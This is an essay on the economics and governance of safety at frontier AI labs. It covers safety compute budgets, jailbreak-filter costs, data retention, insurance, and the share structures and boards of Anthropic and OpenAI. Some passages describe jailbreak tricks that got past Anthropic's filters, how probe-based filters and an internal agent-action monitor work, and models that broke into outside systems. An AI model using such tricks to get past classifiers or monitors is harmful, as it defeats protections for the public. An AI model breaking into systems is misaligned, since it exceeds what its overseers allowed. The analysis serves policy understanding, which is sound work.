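Safety research and filters use a lab's chips all year, whereas the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. Some safeguards also drive customers away. Anthropic told prospective investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company called the returns on its safety investments unclear and did not disclose how much it spends on them.

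### How much research compute goes to safety

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026. This is the best available figure, though it covers only one week. The company counts alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

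Anthropic's research compute cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of the year, so 6% of it would be about $14 million a week. But Anthropic measured the 6% share in the third quarter, when its total compute bill was much higher. If research still made up two thirds of the bill, a week of safety compute cost about $30 million. A full quarter at that rate would cost about $390 million, or 2.3% of revenue.

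The 6% figure leaves out salaries. Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate and an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. El Comercio's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* adds that such research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model. A lab could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still report a low share in a week with a big training run. The figure presumably also excludes filters on customer traffic, since serving customers isn't research.

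News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would make it unrelated to safety. Most outlets agree with Mint and Business Today. If they are right, safety's share may be higher than 6% here because AI-driven research excludes the largest training runs, but this is a guess.

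It is also hard to say what belongs in the 6%. Teaching a model to follow instructions protects the public and makes a better product, so a lab that wanted a higher share could relabel some of its ordinary research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a compulsory minimum for safety compute, with labs required to publish nearly all the code and results that compute produces. A lab would then have little reason to count commercially valuable work toward its safety quota, because rivals could copy it.

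Publications are a poor substitute for compute data. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of labs' publications by subject. But labs have commercial reasons to keep their non-safety research secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated its pace. It doesn't say in which direction, but presumably safety's share would rise. If so, competition is one reason that share isn't higher.

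In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

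Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk. To illustrate with invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it would have promised the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If it was using 500 units a year by the end, the team's 5 would be 1%. The promised 20% is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of the compute Anthropic was using at the time. But the broken promise does show how easily a safety budget can go to other work when nobody outside the lab can check it and every chip has a more profitable use.

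### Filters that check every request

Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for one safeguard, a set of filters designed to detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes the first version, in which one filter checks the customer's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Both filters are smaller language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content.

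These filters increased inference compute by 23.7%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

Attackers still found ways round them. They could scatter a dangerous question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model call chemicals by harmless names. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a single filter that checks the request and the answer together. It caught more of these tricks but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

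They then made it much cheaper to run. While a model writes, it calculates a huge number of intermediate values. The final system applies a simple formula, called a probe, to those values to estimate whether the conversation is dangerous. Because the model has already calculated the values, the probe needs almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

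This version needs 3.5% as much compute as the old filters. If those added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the old system refused 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the old system's other figure, 0.38%, would imply.

The cheaper system appears to protect at least as well as the old filters. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old filters. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so luck could explain part of the difference. All the researchers work for Anthropic, and they tested only requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter for cyberattacks may be harder to build, because an attacker's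 request can look much like a defender's.

### What overhead costs in sales

Suppose a lab's chips can answer 100 requests a second without a filter. If the filter adds 23.7% to the compute for each request, the same chips can answer only 100 ÷ 1.237, or about 81. In general, an overhead of o displaces a share of sales equal to

o ÷ (1 + o).

The table applies this to a lab that, without the filter, could sell $17 billion a quarter, roughly Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 1% column rounds up the estimate for the newer version.

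| Situation | Cost per quarter at 23.7% | Cost per quarter at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips full, and the lab turns customers away | $3.3bn | $0.17bn |
| Chips full, and the lab rents more at its average cost | about $0.6bn | about $0.025bn |
| Chips idle | little more than electricity | little more than electricity |

The first row is an upper bound, since a lab can take chips from research or turn away its lowest-paying customers. The second row uses Anthropic's ratio of almost $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. This row is probably more accurate for the third quarter, though the extra compute Anthropic rented then cost more than average.

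Refusals cost a lab little if customers just send another request. Losing 0.05% of $17 billion in quarterly sales would come to $8.5 million, and losing 0.38% would come to about $65 million. The real loss could be larger because refusals aren't spread evenly across customers. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other filters did, so a biology company might get far more refusals than a bank and take all its business elsewhere.

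A lab with an expensive filter has a reason to drop it, but also a reason to make it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues say that the old version's overhead and refusals limited its practical use. For a company of Anthropic's present size, reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1% could be worth up to $3.1 billion a quarter, which would pay for a great deal of research. Commercial pressure supports safety here, as long as the lab has already decided it must have a filter.

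### Customers who would not let Anthropic keep their data

A record-keeping rule caused Anthropic more trouble with customers. When it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began storing all requests and answers for 30 days. Regulated businesses generally wanted "zero data retention", under which the lab checks an exchange and then discards it. Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking one exchange at a time doesn't reveal the pattern, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

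Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

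Some large customers restricted their use of Claude. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia did not use Anthropic's models for its more sensitive work and used its own models for proprietary projects. Booz Allen, a government contractor, barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, demanded an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before offering the latest model to its customers.

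Many regulated firms understood Anthropic's reasoning but still couldn't use the models. They would have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts before another company could store the data.

No one has published a measure of the revenue Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. thezvi mentions the rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, alongside unpopular models and a strong rival. Price may have mattered more, since the Financial Times reported in August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well (summarised in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also exempted its latest Opus model from the rule, so a bank that used Opus because it couldn't accept the terms for Fable was still a paying customer.

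Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, a security firm, predicted that organisations would slowly get used to the 30-day retention requirement, but Anthropic gave way first. On 1 September it announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and on 23 November it began releasing an early version. Customers still have to keep their records for 30 days, but they can keep them in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records from time to time and alerts the customer if it finds something suspicious. Anthropic spent hundreds of hours on the design with customers and doesn't charge for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

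The new arrangement keeps most of the detection but lets the customer decide how to respond. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the attackers are the customer's own staff, or if nobody there has time to read the alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the records behind it, so it may have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer based on the alert alone.

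### Restricted features, refused customers and the Pentagon

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with safeguards designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only approved customers can use it. Anthropic loses some sales because some security firms fail or skip the vetting. But restricting Mythos also lets Anthropic sell the model to the general public, which it might otherwise consider too risky, so the restriction may bring in more money than it costs.

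There is at least a rough figure for the revenue lost by refusing customers. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That would be a considerable sacrifice for a company that earned $4.59 billion in 2025. But the estimate is his own, and he published it while defending Anthropic's patriotism in an argument with the American government.

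That argument was over military use. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that the dispute was still unresolved in June.

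The contract was small, worth at most about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. The larger danger was that companies with government business would stop using Claude too. When Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court in March, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

A company that wants a court to act quickly has a reason to emphasise its losses, and Anthropic's accounts show no such loss. Revenue rose by 144% in the quarter after the sanctions. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the publicity also brought in some customers,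 and Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps.

A smaller lab might not have survived the same treatment. An ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can only withdraw its own business, but a government can also scare away other customers. This makes refusing a government particularly expensive for a lab, even when the refusal protects people who will never be its customers.

### What business buyers ask for

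In response to all these costs, Amodei argues that companies want models they can control and understand. Sales figures are consistent with his claim. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic receives most of the spending on Vercel's developer platform, where its average price per token in July was 4.4 times that of the other providers. These figures don't prove his claim, since developers may pay extra for Claude because it writes better code.

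The argument over data retention is better evidence, because customers had to say what they would accept. Eight members of a financial-industry security group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months setting conditions for using the most capable models inside large banks. They wanted to settle who holds the data and encryption keys, what automated checks can access, and when a human may look at the data.

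All these conditions concern control, so Amodei is partly right. But the banks wanted control over their own data, and at first this conflicted with a safeguard that protects other people too. The published conditions don't require Anthropic to test its models for help with biological weapons or to prevent them from attacking strangers. The banks may care about these things and leave them to the government, but they don't seem to have made them a condition of buying.

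Help Net Security reports that customers objected to Anthropic's employees reading the records, but not to Anthropic checking them for misuse. They accepted automated scans once employees could no longer read the records. This suggests that business buyers will accept a safeguard that protects outsiders if it burdens them little. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, but these companies wanted the product enough to help redesign it. The consultation didn't include firms that had gone to a competitor.

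Business customers therefore pay for protection against wider harms mainly where the same measure also protects them. A better test of Amodei's claim would be whether the buyer in a tender between two models with similar abilities and prices chose the one less dangerous to outsiders.

### Incidents, lawsuits and investigations

A lab also benefits from preventing accidents. After an incident, it may have to withdraw a model, stop other work and spend months reassuring customers. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question for investors is what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow.

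In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform, which left many chances for something to go wrong. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and Mint reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in a month. Most of the blocked actions were probably harmless or trivial, but a company whose models have already broken into outside systems has good reason to pay for the checks. It pays mainly to avoid embarrassment and disruption to itself. A firm that is broken into also has to clean up its computers, and the lab pays for that only if it offers to or a court makes it.

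Lawsuits can cost a lab a great deal when the victims are easy to identify. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. The case was about copyright, but it shows that an AI company can face a legal bill far larger than an ordinary fine.

It is hard to prove that a chatbot injured someone, partly because its effects on users are uncertain. Anthropic has told investors that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour are "not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic. Even so, a lawsuit may change a product long before a verdict. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls within days and introduced them the next month. The timing suggests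 that the lawsuit prompted them, though newspapers covered the case widely and OpenAI may have feared the publicity as much as the court.

Liability works worst when a stranger misuses a model. If a criminal used several models, a textbook and an online forum to plan an attack, his victims would struggle to prove that the attack depended on one lab's weak filter, and they might never learn which models he used. The retained records that Anthropic's customers disliked could help identify those models, so a lab that stores less data may also be harder to sue successfully.

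Investigators can act without an injured plaintiff and demand documents that customers never see. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. Governments can also act much faster than courts, as they did in June 2026, when an order took two of Anthropic's models offline. But investigators tend to follow complaints and scandals, so labs face less pressure over dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Official pressure also doesn't always favour caution. In the Pentagon dispute, the government used its powers against Anthropic for refusing to relax a safeguard.

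### Insurance and harms larger than the company

An insurer needs enough past claims to work out how much a precaution helps before it can reward that precaution with a lower premium. Insurers have plenty of claims from data breaches but none from an AI-designed epidemic.

The available cover is also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. If an accident caused $200 billion of damage, a $300 million policy would pay for 0.15% of it. The premium would reflect only the first $300 million of losses, so the insurer would have almost no reason to ask whether the lab had reduced the chance of a far larger loss.

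Several American insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. This could help safety a little, because a company that can't insure itself against its AI agent's mistakes has more reason to buy a reliable agent. That incentive protects the buyer and anyone the buyer harms who can sue.

For the largest harms, the limit is what the lab's owners can lose. Let p be the probability of a disaster, w the chance that the lab bears the cost, H the total harm and V the value of the company to its owners. Their expected loss is

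p × w × min(H, V),

where min(H, V) means the smaller of the two. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would make it less likely by one chance in 5,000. The precaution prevents an average of $2 billion of harm, so society should want it. If the company is worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation that Anthropic sought, and would certainly have to pay, the precaution saves its owners only $0.4 billion. They would lose money by taking it. (The harm and the probabilities are invented.)

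By this measure, a rich lab has a much stronger incentive than a poor one. When Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023, the same precaution would have saved its owners $0.8 million. Now that they have far more to lose, the incentive to prevent disasters that do less than $2 trillion of harm is limited mainly by w, the chance that anyone can trace the harm to the lab and make it pay, rather than by the company's size. Victims would also find it hard to collect $2 trillion, because most of the company's value is expected profits, which a disaster could wipe out.

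Anthropic also warns investors of "existential risks to humanity". If its AI killed everyone, no court or insurer would be left to charge the company for the harm, and thezvi points out that its shares and bonds would perform identically.

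## Who controls the company

Where no court or insurer makes a lab pay for harm, its precautions depend on what the people in charge care about and who can overrule them. Directors of an ordinary American company already have some freedom to be cautious. Courts rarely second-guess decisions made in good faith, so directors can delay a product if they can argue that waiting protects the company's long-term value. That argument is hard to make when the delay protects only people with no connection to the company.

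### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company may put the public's safety ahead of some profit without having to give a commercial reason. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense.

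Directors' duty to balance profit against other people's interests and the company's purpose is loose. They meet it if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and don't decide something that no sensible person would approve. Anthropic's board could probably defend either releasing a worrying model in March or holding it until June. The company's purpose is also broad. Its 2021 founding document referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions changed to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

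Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. A hospital hacked by an AI agent could sue for the damage, but not over the board's neglect of its duty. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in mid-2026, that was about $19 billion worth. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. A campaigner could now afford enough shares to sue, though the loose standard would make the case hard to win.

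Axios thought the status might lead some investors to value the shares less. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, so demand was strong despite any discount.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated the right to profits from the right to vote. The table summarises the share classes described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
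|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | one per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | yes |
| F | a company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes most of the directors | no |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters | no |
| N | mainly business partners | none, unless the law requires it | yes |

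The single Class F share carries more votes as the number of Class A votes grows. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes, it carries 1,004, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, it carries 2,008. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the other shareholders, though the founders would still have about 22% of the Class A votes through their own shares.

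The founders did not have this power before. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

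Anthropic created an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023 to choose four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, and the business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could tell whether managers were being evasive but would need outside help to judge whether a model was dangerous.

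Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, which the fund can't vote.

### Who would win a dispute over a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and the trustees want three more months of testing, but the founders want to sell it now. The trustees can't order the delay, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can appeal to the four directors they chose, who could outvote the other three and tell the company to wait. If the four refused, the trust could replace them, and the founders' Class F share has no vote on those seats. If Dario Amodei ignored the board, the directors could dismiss him, since a Delaware board appoints the company's officers.

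Under these rules, the trust would win. But thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. He says employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the outcome could depend on the staff who have pledged the most. They may care more about the mission than an average investor does, but a costly delay would also reduce the value of their gifts.

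Timing would help the founders too. Replacing four directors might take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trust has a much better chance of influencing a decision that takes months, such as whether to train a far more powerful model. The founders could also threaten to resign. They lead research, computing and much of the safety work, so if they all left, the board might not have much of a company to govern.

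The founders might want the delay and the trustees oppose it, perhaps for fear that a less careful rival will take the lead. The founders would start with the advantage because they run the company, and Amodei could keep the model in testing. The trust's directors could order a release or dismiss him, but they would have to overrule the model's developers on whether it was safe. The directors would probably give way unless the company was running out of money.

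If the founders want a delay, it will therefore probably happen, but the trust might not be able to get one without their support. Investors would struggle to prevent a delay in either case. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But shareholders who feared a disaster would be just as powerless to stop a hasty release that the founders and the trust both favoured. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and tried to use their majority.

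### OpenAI's board and its investors

OpenAI's original board had more formal power than Anthropic's trust, but it still lost. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and anything more belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

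In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many of the employees owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

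The episode showed that a board can't use its power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff will leave with him. It did not directly test whether directors can choose safety over profit, because the board had not been trying to delay a particular model. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's trust may handle a dispute more skilfully, but its directors would also face the threat of staff leaving if they dismissed a popular founder.

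Investors then used conditions on their funding to change OpenAI's structure, without needing a majority of votes. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank made part of a much larger investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of the year.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. This removed the cap on profits and turned the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained stronger safety terms than the ordinary law provides. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt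 a model's release.

On paper, these rules are stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors may decide that a safety delay costs shareholders too much, while OpenAI's are not supposed to consider that cost. Public officials can also hold OpenAI to its commitments. However, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards when the restructuring took effect, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might also ask the attorneys general to loosen the rules if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

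Anthropic's trust has had a comparable weakness. Fortune reported in the same article that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it.

### Labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX

At the other three companies, no separate body is responsible for a lab's mission. Google's founders hold about half the votes in its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. SpaceX's public listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These founders could accept a costly delay, and other shareholders could do little to stop them.

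Attempts to bind these labs to a mission have not lasted. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024.

Meta's history shows that a founder with secure control can resist caution. For years, the company rejected shareholders' proposals about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Investors with more votes might have made Meta act sooner.

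### What the listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private sale to business partners raised

980 million × $83 + $26 billion = $107.3 billion.

Some of this went to founders and other existing shareholders, who sold some of the shares. Anthropic had expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees, enough to pay its compute commitments for the year to September 2027 with about $14 billion left over. It is now less likely to need new investors while a model is on hold, so for some time it won't have to accept conditions like those investors imposed on OpenAI.

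The share price will put a new kind of pressure on Anthropic's managers. The company now reports its results every quarter, and delaying a model's release from September to October can turn a good quarter into a disappointing one. Investors can't vote the managers out, but they can sell their shares, which can push the price down. Anthropic pays its staff largely in shares, so if the price fell by 20%, it would have to hand out 25% more shares to give them the same pay. It would also raise less money from its next sale of shares. Index funds won't react to a disappointing quarter, because they buy whatever is in a stock market index. They may take up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

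Employees will find it much easier to sell their shares on the stock market. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On the stock market they can sell whenever the company's trading rules allow. A researcher who has already sold can object to a release, or resign over it, without risking her savings. But she also has less to lose if the release goes wrong a year later, and staff who are waiting to sell may not welcome a delay that lowers the share price.

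Shareholders can also sue if a prospectus contains a serious misstatement, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If Anthropic overstated how thoroughly it tests its models and one of them caused a disaster, it could have to pay damages. This gives the company a reason to test properly, but also a reason to promise less. Suing over a delay would be harder, because Anthropic has warned investors that it may put its purpose first.

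The listing has already produced useful information, including Anthropic's delay to pre-training. Under rules American regulators adopted in 2023, a listed company must also disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That would normally cover a theft of Claude's weights. The rules concern attacks on the company's own systems, so they may not apply if Claude breaks into someone else's systems.

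Altman has given reasons for keeping OpenAI private. In June 2023 he said that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that most investors would find very strange, and he didn't want public shareholders to sue him over them. In December 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company, though he conceded that OpenAI needed a lot of capital. The concern about lawsuits is serious, since a long pause might look very strange to shareholders. But private investors had already pushed OpenAI into restructuring, and a private company also avoids publishing its accounts. OpenAI has since confidentially filed to go public, and Khaleej Times reports that it may list in 2027.

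### Whether the founders' wealth makes them less careful

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares worth $280 million in the offering and kept roughly 240 million shares. At the offer price, each founder's remaining stake was worth about $20 billion. One view is that founder control offers little protection for safety, because the founders gain from growth just as other investors do.

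But a founder bears only a small part of what a delay costs. In the earlier example, a delay costs a lab $450 million in profit and prevents an average of $2 billion of harm, of which $200 million would have fallen on the lab. Shareholders as a group therefore lose $250 million. A founder with 1.4% of the shares loses

1.4% × $250 million = $3.5 million,

while the delay saves other people an average of $1.8 billion. She would choose to wait if she cared about a stranger's dollar even 0.2% as much as her own. Someone who owned the whole company would have to care about 14% as much. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of her Anthropic shares, which would reduce her personal loss to $700,000.

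Class F gives people with a tenth of the shares a majority of the votes, so they can act on concern for strangers while other shareholders bear most of the cost. A founder could act on other motives in the same way, such as wanting to beat a rival out of pride.

The founders' beliefs may matter more than their wealth. Anthropic argues that it has to stay at the frontier to make AI safer. A founder who believes that will see a delay as a danger to the mission as well as to profits. She could justify releasing the model under the company's public benefit purpose by arguing that the release served humanity. Founders with secure control can follow their own judgement even if investors disagree, whether they want to delay a release or hurry it.

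Class F will end once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row and a further 450 days have passed. Anthropic then takes the share back without paying for it. (When the first public prospectus came out, the Los Angeles Times gave the wait as about three years.) After Class F ends, Class A holders would elect the directors that the trust does not choose. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust would keep its majority and would no longer have to contend with the founders. thezvi expects Class F to end well after the date Anthropic gives for AI that far surpasses humans, so the founders would still be in charge when the most important decisions are made.

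## What other industries show

Founders who control the votes can ignore investors, but they still have to pay for chips. Frontier labs have had too few accidents for anyone to measure whether money problems make them careless, but economists have measured this in older industries, where accidents are more common.

### Profits, debt and accidents

Airline accidents are hard to hide, so the records are good. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Fatal accidents were too rare to study alone (the average airline had one every six years), so she also counted accidents that caused serious injuries or substantial damage to the aircraft. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs), so the cost of a crash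 could not be the reason for a low margin.

Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. If profit made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, so it probably doesn't just reflect good managers making some airlines both more profitable and safer.

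Most of the effect seems to come from smaller airlines. At the largest ones, Rose found no clear relation between profit and accidents. In her data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, small airlines reported 4–8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin, while large airlines reported more when they were more profitable. The result for large airlines may reflect differences in reporting, since careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more money than a small airline, so Rose's findings are a warning mainly for a lab that runs short of it.

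*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) uses much more data, with injury records from 25,380 American workplaces for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. Because injuries rose after the debt did, they probably hadn't caused it. But companies that borrow heavily may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

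They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- The credit crisis of 2007–2008 caught some companies with large debts falling due.
- Rising oil prices gave oil producers extra money for the other businesses they owned.

Higher cash flow reduced injuries in all three comparisons, by roughly 8–12% for a typical increase (one standard deviation). A hidden factor could have distorted one comparison, but it is less likely that different factors distorted all three in the same direction.

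A precaution costs money now and earns it back slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, so a company short of cash may skip one that would eventually pay for itself. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, American investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control. The interest rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom rises if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which could put similar pressure on Anthropic to cut costs.

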